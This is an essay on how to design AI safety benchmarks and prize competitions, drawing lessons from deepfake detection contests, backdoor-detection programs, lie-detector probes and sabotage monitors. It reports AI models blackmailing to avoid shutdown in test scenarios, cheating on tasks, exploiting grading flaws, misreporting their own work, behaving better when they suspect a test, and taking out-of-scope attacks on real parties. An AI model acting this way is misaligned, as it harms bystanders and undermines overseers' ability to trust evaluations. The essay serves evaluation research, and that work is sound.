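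The classifiers may be recognizing how the organizers prepared the models. In the 2022 contest, the organizers made poisoned networks by training clean ones further. If the clean networks in the dataset did not get similar extra training, traces of that training would distinguish the poisoned ones. A real attacker might leave the same traces, but so would anyone who adapts a public model for an innocent purpose, so a detector that relied on them would raise many false alarms.

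TrojAI offers further hints. In Reese and colleagues' analysis, detectors were fairly insensitive to a model's architecture but very sensitive to its learning rate, number of training passes and accuracy. The organizers chose these training settings, which have no necessary connection with a backdoor. But the sample was tiny, with about 300 models representing some 900 million possible combinations of settings in the February 2021 round.

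Safety benchmarks resemble deepfake benchmarks only loosely when it comes to shortcuts. Researchers confirmed that deepfake detectors were using the silence at the start of recordings by trimming it, which lowered the detectors' scores. A comparable test for detectors of poisoned models would put clean models through every step of the poisoning process except the poisoning itself, but none of these studies reports one.

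Even if such a classifier detects real signs of poisoning, it may be of little use outside a competition. Huster and colleagues focused on rounds with at least 40 labeled training models per architecture. Someone who downloads one suspicious model from the internet usually doesn't have such a collection.

### Perfect scores on 12 language models

TrojAI's April 2024 round covered language models, which are expensive to make, so its test set had only 12 of them. Four teams reached a perfect AUC. If half of the models were poisoned, as in the program as a whole, each team's AUC was calculated from only 36 pairs of one poisoned and one clean model.

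The organizers had also admitted a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 rejected models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar switch lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the drop is not always large. But the admission rule clearly made some detectors look better, as Deepfake-Eval-2024 may also do by leaving out fakes that nobody could identify.

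Detection also depended on how the organizers inserted the backdoor. Some of the April 2024 models had learned to give the harmful response immediately after the trigger, and others at a random point later in the text. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, had an average AUC of 0.998 on the first group and 0.865 on the second. A benchmark with only the first group would have made the probes look almost perfect.

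### A misleading measure in 2023

For the second Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2023, the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). Entrants received the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers, the inputs that produced them.

The contest scored entrants on the share of outputs their guesses could make the model produce, and on recall, which measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one entrant's best run scored 0.987 on producing the outputs but only 0.167 on recall. Random sentences resembling the known triggers had a recall of 0.14 because they happened to share some words with the planted ones.

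Other teams had the same difficulty. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best recall in the competition was about 0.16 and questions whether recovering the planted triggers is feasible. Many different inputs can lead a model to the same output, so an entrant can succeed on the first measure without finding any of the planted triggers. The media competitions had very similar scoring problems, since a detector could look good or useless depending on the scoring rule.

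### Detectors of lies and sabotage

Other safety detectors look for bad behavior that nobody has planted. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. They reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, which is much better generalization than most deepfake detectors have achieved, but still considered the probes too weak to serve as a robust defense.

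Kretschmar and colleagues got less encouraging results from a wider test the same year, *Liars' Bench*, which contains lies and honest answers from four models in seven datasets. Existing lie detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone was not enough to determine whether the model was lying.

The choice of test cases also matters for monitors, which are AI models that review another model's actions for signs of harm. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, the share of sabotage that one monitor missed depended heavily on how researchers had prepared the cases (Faisal, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, 2026). This closely resembles the problem of distribution shift, though how much a monitor's performance drops varies a great deal.

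### Training a model on cases like the test

Many safety benchmarks test a model's own behavior. In one set of tests by Anthropic, a model acts as an assistant in a fictional company and has a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The model initially misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three tests.

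They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%.

This training almost solved the problem on the tests, but it did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

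In another dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so the conversations look quite unlike the tests. Training on it lowered the misbehavior rate about as far with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model had the best overall result for misaligned behavior on an older version of the company's audit. The quality of the answers was crucial, as the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

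This pattern resembles what happened with media detectors trained on one kind of fake, and with the language models that Singh and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena data. In each case, preparing for material like the test improved performance on that material much more than on other material. As with the Arena, this is not strictly leaderboard overfitting.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic designed both the tests and the audits, and an audit result is itself a benchmark result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, gives some further support. It was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differed in other ways.

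### Safety or general ability?

A model's safety score can also rise simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

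Pagon and colleagues made a similar complaint about AIGVDBench, a video benchmark on which general-purpose networks did almost as well as specialized detectors. The parallel is loose, because in both cases the correlation may arise because a model that understands more really is better at spotting a forgery or a dangerous request. The correlation becomes a problem when people use the score to claim something more specific, such as that a new safety method works. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* raised the same objection to deepfake benchmarks.

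### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike the videos used to test a detector, a language model may well suspect that it is being tested. UK AISI examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

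A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion matters, as cheema discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In its automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge rated how strongly those states linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The link met the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

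A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

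Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models on peralice's full benchmark, in about 10% of attempts compared with about 30% for the next best. But it exploited a grading flaw in an ordinary programming task, and in some answers it misreported what its own code did. Its low cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect skill at recognizing artificial temptations.

This resembles a shortcut in that the model's behavior depends on a cue that exists only in the test. But a deepfake detector uses the opening silence only if its training data linked silence to fakes, while a capable language model can reason from clues that nobody trained it on, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity for wrongdoing. Removing one clue may leave plenty of others. None of the media competitions had a comparable problem.

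### Few real failures, and disputed labels

Deepfake-Eval-2024 could draw on thousands of suspicious items that people had come across online. Well-documented cases of serious misbehavior by AI models are much rarer. In one such case, the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

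Nine runs of one evaluation with one model are too few and too similar for a general test set. Safety researchers therefore have to create most of their examples by planting backdoors, instructing models to lie or writing fictional dilemmas. Facebook's organizers were in a better position because they could add deepfakes from the internet to the ones they had made.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the worst of the UK incidents, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, one could attribute the attack to a factual mistake rather than a willingness to do harm.

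The researchers found this explanation inadequate. The model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who follow this advice will record more failures in the same transcripts than those who excuse the model.

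Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Better training or the models' greater awareness of tests could explain the improvement. The same score fits both explanations, which have very different implications for how the models will behave in use.

Backdoor competitions have a milder version of this problem. The organizers know which models they poisoned, but a clean model can develop a similar weakness on its own. If nearly all its training pictures of cows show grass, it may label anything on grass a cow. TrojAI's detectors often flagged such models. These flags counted as false alarms, even though the weakness was real and an attacker might be able to exploit it. Organizers of synthetic media competitions may also have to decide how to label some cases, as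 with the synthetic voices in Facebook's clips, but once they set the rule, the label depends only on how the file was made.

### Are the media lessons too optimistic, or irrelevant?

One can argue from these differences that the media competitions give too hopeful a picture. Their detectors failed even on material that did not react to being tested, and organizers could measure the failure because they had labeled examples from the outside world. Safety evaluators have few such examples, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The gap between benchmark results and behavior in use could then be larger than in any media competition, and harder to detect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let evaluators monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

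The opposite argument is that the media results are irrelevant. A deepfake detector fails because it learned the wrong patterns, whereas a model that behaves well only in tests may have learned exactly what its developers wanted and chosen when to apply it. On this view, evaluators can learn nothing about such a model from studying video files and would do better to study its reasoning and internal states.

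That argument is too sweeping. It hardly applies to tests of backdoor detectors, lie detectors and monitors, which are detectors like those in the media competitions and have shown similar weaknesses. Behavioral benchmarks can also fail without the model recognizing the test. Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset may have failed to generalize because it was too narrow.

The argument applies more strongly to private test sets, the remedy that the media competitions rely on most. Keeping the items secret prevents developers from training on them, but a model can suspect that a dilemma was invented without having seen it before. A capable model could therefore score better than it deserves even on a secret test.

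## How should an AI safety competition reward generalization?

A safety competition rewards generalization only if most of the score comes from kinds of cases that entrants could not prepare for. The organizers therefore need many kinds of cases, which are harder to produce than large numbers of similar ones.

Suppose a foundation launches a contest for tools that detect when a language model gives an answer it has reason to believe false. Each tool receives a conversation and a record of the model's internal activity, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the organizers use a working definition that counts a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly in at least nine of ten neutral conversations.

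### What a win should prove

The foundation first writes down the claim it wants to make about the winner: the tool caught at least half of the lies while flagging no more than 1% of honest answers, on models and in situations its makers had never seen. So the final test must include unfamiliar models, and the ranking can't depend on AUC, which hardly reflects performance at such a low false positive rate.

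A claim this specific makes the result less useful to other people. A laboratory sorting thousands of conversations for staff to read can tolerate many more false alarms, so a losing tool might suit it better. But without a specific claim, the organizers have no principle for choosing the weights that decide the winner. In DeepID, any of three teams could have won, depending on how much weight the organizers gave to invented identity cards.

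Organizers may also need to stop entries from winning in ways that defeat the contest's purpose. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* describes a contest for game-playing agents driven by language models. The organizers set an agent's score for a game to zero if it used its language model too little, because conventional game-playing programs could otherwise have dominated.

### Which cases to keep back

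Cases belong to the same family if the organizers produced them in the same way. In one family, the organizers instruct the model to lie. In a second, it plays a salesperson with a faulty product. In others, it covers up a mistake in its own work or pretends to be worse at a task than it is. The foundation releases the first two families for training and keeps the others for the final test, along with several models absent from the released data.

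The evidence for holding back whole families is strong. In both SAFE's video contest and the TrojAI backdoor program, detectors that did well on familiar material often did much worse on unfamiliar kinds. Holding back families also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to invent each one, and it stops being new once the organizers publish it.

Keeping individual cases secret offers less protection if they closely resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize is a series of contests with colored-grid puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that AI models can now overfit even private puzzles that are too similar to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the contest's newest benchmark, describes how a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically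 and train on the reasoning that worked. This can continue until the training puzzles cover most of what the private set could contain.

When Chollet and the other organizers tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning used the contest's number codes for colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the contest. This is their one piece of direct evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but they cannot say how much the training helped it.

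The organizers therefore recommend private tests that differ in kind from anything public. Their new benchmark consists of small games without instructions. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

The foundation could adapt this idea by training a simple detector on each family and testing it on the others. If a detector trained on the salesperson cases does almost as well on the cover-up cases, the two should count as one family. There is no evidence yet on how well this would work for lies.

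### More cases or more families?

Suppose one tool is right on 80% of cases and another on 84%. If each tool is scored on a separate set of n cases, the standard error of the difference is √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.16)/n). The four-point gap equals two standard errors when n is about 740.

The contest needs fewer cases if both tools face the same ones and tend to make the same mistakes. If they disagree on only one case in ten, about 250 cases are enough. But with a true gap of four points, the measured gap will reach two standard errors only about half the time. Reaching that threshold four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases. All these figures assume that the cases are independent, so 740 rewordings of 50 situations would not count as 740 cases.

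They also measure performance only on the families in the test. If a tool's accuracy varies a lot between families, its average depends on which ones the organizers chose. The table assumes an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of ten points between families. The last column shows how uncertain the average is as an estimate of accuracy across all similar families.

| Families | Cases in each | Total cases | Standard error |
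|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 2.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same eight families barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 800 cases over 40 families cuts it almost in half.

In SAFE, the top teams' mean AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the seven held-back generators. Seven values with that range typically have a standard deviation of about 0.085, so the standard error of their average is 0.085/√7, or about 0.03. The two leading teams were only 0.02 apart on these generators. More clips from the same seven would have revealed little about performance on an eighth. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 70 generators.

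The comparison between the two teams may be somewhat more precise than this because both faced the same generators, but only to the extent that the same generators were hard for both.

### Looking for shortcuts before launch

In the first family, every lie comes after an instruction to lie. If the honest answers come from ordinary conversations, a tool can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. The foundation can remove this shortcut by telling the model to lie about one topic and then asking it about another, so that lies and honest answers come after the same instructions.

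Another shortcut is to check whether the answer is true. This works on questions about geography but not when a model lies about what it has just done, because that can't be looked up. The foundation therefore also includes innocent mistakes, which are wrong answers to questions the model also gets wrong in neutral conversations. A tool that flags these mistakes as lies raises false alarms.

Before launch, the organizers run some deliberately crude detectors. One uses only the length of the answer, and another reads only the question. Both should do no better than guessing. *ARC-AGI-3* used a similar check, in which a program played each game at random. In up to a million moves, it was not supposed to beat any level except the easy first one.

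The organizers should also test the checks themselves. *CleanScore* (2026) audits whether a language model has memorized a benchmark by comparing its scores on the original questions and on reworded ones. The paper tested this audit by deliberately leaking material from a multiple-choice test, also called ARC but unrelated to the prize, into a model's training. The leak raised the model's score by 49 points, but the audit detected none of it because the reworded questions kept the answer options word for word. A model that had memorized the options therefore did equally well on both versions. The foundation could likewise plant a known shortcut in a copy of its data and see whether the checks find it.

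These checks take little work to run, but fixing the flaws they find can mean discarding most of the data. When Grommelt and colleagues matched compression and image size in GenImage, less than a quarter of the training images remained. Without such checks, a flaw like the silence in the 1M-Deepfakes data can end up in the official test set.

### What entrants learn during the contest

The ARC Prize is an extreme case of reusing a small test. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that, by 2024, organizers had given entrants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over four competitions. At 50% accuracy, a score on 100 puzzles has a standard error of five points. If all 10,000 entries had been equally good and their luck independent, the top score would have been about 19 points too high by chance. The real effect was surely much smaller, because the entries varied in quality and their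 luck was not independent.

The organizers then made two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for the 2025 contest, one for the live standings and one for the final ranking. The final ranking therefore excludes lucky gains from repeated scoring on the live set, but 120 puzzles are too few to show how much overfitting occurred. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that solved 76.1% of the 120 public puzzles its developer had tuned it on and 72.9% of the hidden ones, and treats the three-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But the standard error of the gap is almost six points, so the results are also compatible with a real drop of more than ten points.

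Comparing public and private scores can also mislead when the two sets differ in difficulty. In the first version of the benchmark, the public puzzles were generally easier than the private ones, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), so a lower private score could have come from harder puzzles rather than overfitting.

The foundation should keep a separate set for the final ranking but can give fairly generous feedback on the live set. Roelofs and colleagues found little harm from repeated scoring in Kaggle competitions, and stricter systems such as the Ladder would hide small improvements that teams need to see. The main expense is a second set of cases. The live set should contain only the released families, since teams could use scores on a held-back family to prepare for it.

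Teams also need a chance to check that their software runs. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had systems find and fix software flaws without human help. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, and the review attributes most of the gap between teams to stability. One team's system stopped working after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. Penalizing such failures is fair if the competition is meant to measure reliability, but the foundation wants to know which tool detects lies best. A rehearsal on a few dummy cases would reveal many of these faults without revealing anything about the real test.

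### Rules on outside data

The foundation could ban outside data, so that teams compete on method alone. DFGC 2021 had such a rule, and its best detectors did badly on other datasets. A ban also produces tools that nobody would use as they are, because a real developer would train on all available data.

Allowing outside data favors teams with money. In NTIRE's contest on generated images, the winner bought pictures from commercial generators that the organizers had left out of the training set. In a safety competition, a company could similarly pay contractors to write dozens of families of lies, some of which would probably resemble the held-back ones.

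On balance, the foundation should allow outside data but require each team to declare it before the final test. It can then report a separate score for families that no team had covered. To check the declarations, it would have to retrain the leading tools, as the DFGC organizers did in 2022. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of rule in otherwise identical contests, so this recommendation rests on what users need.

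Whatever rule a competition sets on outside data, it has to be clear from the start. The removal of the top team in Facebook's challenge shows how much trouble an unclear rule can cause. In one 2026 contest, DrivenData, a company that hosts data-science competitions, allowed outside data except from a list of prohibited sources, but it still had to clarify in February how the rules applied to privately held data.

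The rules should also cover how entries use test data. In another contest, DrivenData required software to process each test item independently. Otherwise, a lie detector could use all the final cases together to adapt to a family that was supposed to be new, which it could not do for a user checking a single answer.

#### Gathering the test after the deadline

A competition needs no rule on outside data if its test cases do not exist until entries close. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, used this approach in a contest for AI systems that write code, based on the benchmark SWE-bench. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects on the website GitHub. Its test problems are public, so developers can train on them. In *Konwinski Prize*, Konwinski (2024) promised $1 million for the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of a new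 set of problems, which his team would collect after the deadline.

The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The winner, a solo developer from Brazil, solved nine of 120 problems (7.5%) and received $50,000, according to ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*. The article compares this with a top score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier version of the public benchmark.

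Much of that difference may be unrelated to memorized problems, because the contest ran offline with limited computing power, which ruled out the largest commercial models. A fairer comparison would run the same entries on old and new problems under the same limits. The result shows that the method is practical, although the winner had to wait more than four months after the deadline. No results from a second round seem to have been published.

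People report new software problems every day, and the eventual fixes gave the Konwinski Prize a way to check solutions. New lies aren't already labeled, but developers keep releasing new models, so the foundation can wait until entries close and then produce its final cases with models that came out afterward. Tools that read a model's internal activity would have to adapt to each new model because every model's network is different. The foundation could give each tool a few hundred labeled answers from the new model, drawn only from the released families, and let it adjust automatically.

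### How to score the tools

To test the foundation's claim, the organizers must measure the share of lies each tool catches while flagging 1% of honest answers. With 20 honest answers per family, nobody could measure a 1% rate for each family separately. The organizers therefore pool 3,000 honest answers from all the families, set each tool's threshold so that it flags at most 30 of them, and use that threshold for every family. Honest answers are easy to collect, because models give them most of the time. The organizers then calculate the share of lies caught in each family and average these shares, so that a large family doesn't count for more than a small one. They also publish each tool's worst families, since a tool can have a good average and still fail completely on one family.

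The AI Cyber Challenge offers some evidence that penalizing false alarms changes who wins. It scaled each team's total score by the accuracy of that team's submissions, and *SoK* identifies accuracy as a major factor in the final ranking.

#### Should a tool have to be right every time?

The foundation could also write four slightly different versions of each situation and give a tool credit only if it judges all four correctly. A tool that changes its verdict when a customer's name changes is probably reacting to something irrelevant.

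Google DeepMind published a benchmark of this kind for language models in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 prompts that are easy for people, in sets of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

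Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴) if its errors are independent. The stricter measure is still useful for comparing strong models, because the top five were within about two points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. The figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because each set started from a prompt that at least one of five models had already failed.

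For the lie contest, consistency should be reported alongside the main score rather than replace it. Measuring consistency groups the 800 cases into 200 sets of four, which makes the result less precise. The four versions in each set also belong to the same family, so a tool could be perfectly consistent on salesperson cases and useless on any other kind.

#### When entrants find a way around the rule

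Any scoring formula can have a loophole. Physicists from CERN's LHCb experiment ran a Kaggle contest in which entries had to pass extra checks meant to keep the results physically meaningful. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the top teams reached a perfect score with a trick that got around these checks. The organizers had expected something like this, so besides the $15,000 for the leaderboard, they had set aside a special prize for the model that physicists judged most useful. Among the top 20 entries, they found several that had not exploited the loophole.

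The foundation should also have experts read the code of the leading entries before it pays anyone. AIcrowd's organizers did this in the contest for game-playing agents and disqualified entries with hard-coded answers aimed at the hidden tests. This review takes experts' time and requires judgment, so the rules need to state the grounds for disqualification beforehand.

### Testing the winners again

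A ranking can become outdated quickly. When the ARC Prize organizers launched their game benchmark in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the rise may have come from a different test setup that let the model keep notes as it played.

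A lie detector can also become less useful because the models it examines change. Six months after the contest, the foundation runs the winning tools on newly released models and a few new model families. It pays two thirds of the prize up front and the rest only if the tool still performs as originally claimed.

Results from TrojAI support the retest. When its evaluators ran detectors on models from other rounds, some detectors that had looked equally good generalized very differently. No comparable evidence supports delaying part of the payment, and the delay could deter teams that need the money sooner. Retesting also requires the organizers to keep the winners' software working and pay for new cases.

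### Secret cases, open methods

Keeping the final cases secret prevents entrants from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Smeu and colleagues discovered the silence in 1M-Deepfakes because they could download the data. The SAFE organizers never released their clips, so outsiders can't look for similar flaws in them.

Organizers' own checks can miss faulty tasks. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified to remove impossible tasks from SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company later audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore still faulty after the first cleanup.

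First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, keeps its material secret only until the test is over. For its third round, in October 2026, it gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, then had 30 experts grade the anonymized solutions. Within a week of the grading, it published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the source code and the logs. Anyone can now check this material for errors, but the project needs new problems for every round. The foundation would also have to keep replacing its families, which is the most expensive part of the plan. It could save some money by publishing only part of the test, as Kelly and colleagues did with about 20% of their prompts.

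Organizers can publish the test procedure from the beginning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compact long histories. It is debatable whether the official test should include such settings, but OpenAI could raise the question only because it knew how the test worked.

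Publishing the winning tools is riskier. Facebook declined to use its challenge's winning software partly because people could learn how to trick it. If a lie detector were published, a developer could train a model until the detector stopped flagging it, and that model might lie in ways the detector misses. But outsiders need the code to tell whether a tool relies on a shortcut. The foundation could reasonably give the code to independent researchers immediately and to everyone else after the retest.

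The ARC Prize requires winners to publish their methods. Since 2025, its rules have also required teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. This makes it harder for a team to hide an approach that did badly on the private test, and other researchers can learn from those failures.

### Are prizes a poor way to fund safety research?

A critic could object that prizes pay only for success, and only after the work is done. Most entrants earn nothing, and those without savings or an employer's support may not enter. Prizes also draw effort toward whatever the organizers can score, but some of the most important safety questions, such as how to tell what a model believes, don't yet have a scoring rule.

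The ARC Prize offers a partial answer. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best private score on the prize's second benchmark rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline. It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the prize money, since commercial AI models improved greatly in the same year and entrants could build on the same advances. But a funder choosing grants in 2025 would have struggled to know which of 1,455 teams to support. Prizes have an advantage over grants when nobody knows which approach will work and a fixed test can identify one that does.

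Lie detection meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because good test cases are scarce. SafeBench, a contest run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, offered prizes for creating tests. From March 2024 to February 2025, it accepted benchmarks on robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The center's *$250K in Prizes* listed three prizes of $50,000 in the contest rules. Nearly 100 teams or individuals submitted benchmarks, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

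A panel of judges chose the winners, partly on how clearly each benchmark assessed safety. Experts can recognize a well-made benchmark, but they can't tell by reading it whether a good score predicts safe behavior when a model is in use. A contest can include some direct testing of the benchmarks. *Evaluation Metric* describes a contest for benchmarks that measure language models early in training, which based part of the score on how the benchmarks performed on hidden versions of the models. The foundation could similarly score a proposed lie-detection benchmark by whether it ranks detectors in the same order as a secret set of cases does.

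A competition can also give grants to its entrants. For the *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, Amazon selected ten university teams and funded them to attack or defend AI programming assistants. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud-computing credits, and that the organizers penalized defenders that blocked too many harmless requests. Funding the teams removes the objection about unpaid work, but it cost about $2.5 million before any prizes, ten times as much as SafeBench, and the challenge excluded everyone Amazon had not selected.

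For the lie contest, the foundation should probably spend more on cases than on the prize. It could pay outsiders to invent some of the families, much as Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 to people who find tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If no tool meets the claim, the foundation keeps the prize money, and researchers still get a set of cases that they know current tools fail.
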